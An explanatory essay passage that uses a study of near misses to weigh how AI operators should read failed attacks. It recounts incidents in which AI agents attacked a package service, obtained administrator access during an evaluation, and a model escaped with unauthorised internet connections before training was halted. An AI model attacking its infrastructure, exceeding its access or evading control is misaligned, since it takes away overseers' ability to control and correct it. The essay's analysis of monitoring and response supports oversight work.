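A narrow escape can make people less cautious. In one experiment in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), people controlling a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through a dust storm or wait. Those who had learned that earlier rovers came through similar storms unharmed were more willing to drive on than those who hadn't, although both groups had the same figures for the danger. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss makes a risk feel smaller even when people's estimate of the odds stays the same.

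Driving a simulated rover is quite different from deciding, as a security team, whether to stop an evaluation. The rover's drivers also knew the odds, so a lucky escape gave them no reason to change their minds. Security staff usually don't know the odds, so a failed attack can be real evidence to them that a barrier works, but they would be wrong to credit the barrier if the attack failed by luck.

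A near miss can therefore reasonably be read as a sign of resilience, because the system coped when something went wrong, or as a warning, because the same thing could happen again with a worse result. The failed attack on OpenAI's package service on 8 May could have supported either reading at the time. Agents already had administrator access by the time of the 27 June alert, after which staff let the evaluation continue.

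The choice depends mainly on what stopped the attack and whether it would do so again. In the billing example, an access rule that covers every closed file would probably stop the next agent too. If the agent failed only because it never looked in the folder with the open copy, the next one may look there. The number of barriers left also matters. An agent stopped by the first of four barriers has tested only that one and still had three to get through, but one stopped by the last has shown that the first three don't work against it.

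Both readings can also be correct at once, because a failed attack is evidence of how often agents attack as well as how well the barrier works. Suppose an operator expects one serious attack a year with a 10% chance of success, or about one breach a decade. The operator then discovers five attacks in a single month, all of which failed. The operator might reasonably conclude that the barrier is better than expected and lower the estimated chance of success to 7%. But if the attacks continue at 60 a year, the operator should now expect about four breaches a year, roughly forty times the original estimate.

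The escape of 20 September was a near miss of this mixed kind. Monitoring detected the model's activity within 15 minutes, and the model had only limited internet access. Yet DIGIT reports that the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection, so most of the delay came after detection. Under a policy OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI took the episode as a warning and suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. By November it had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
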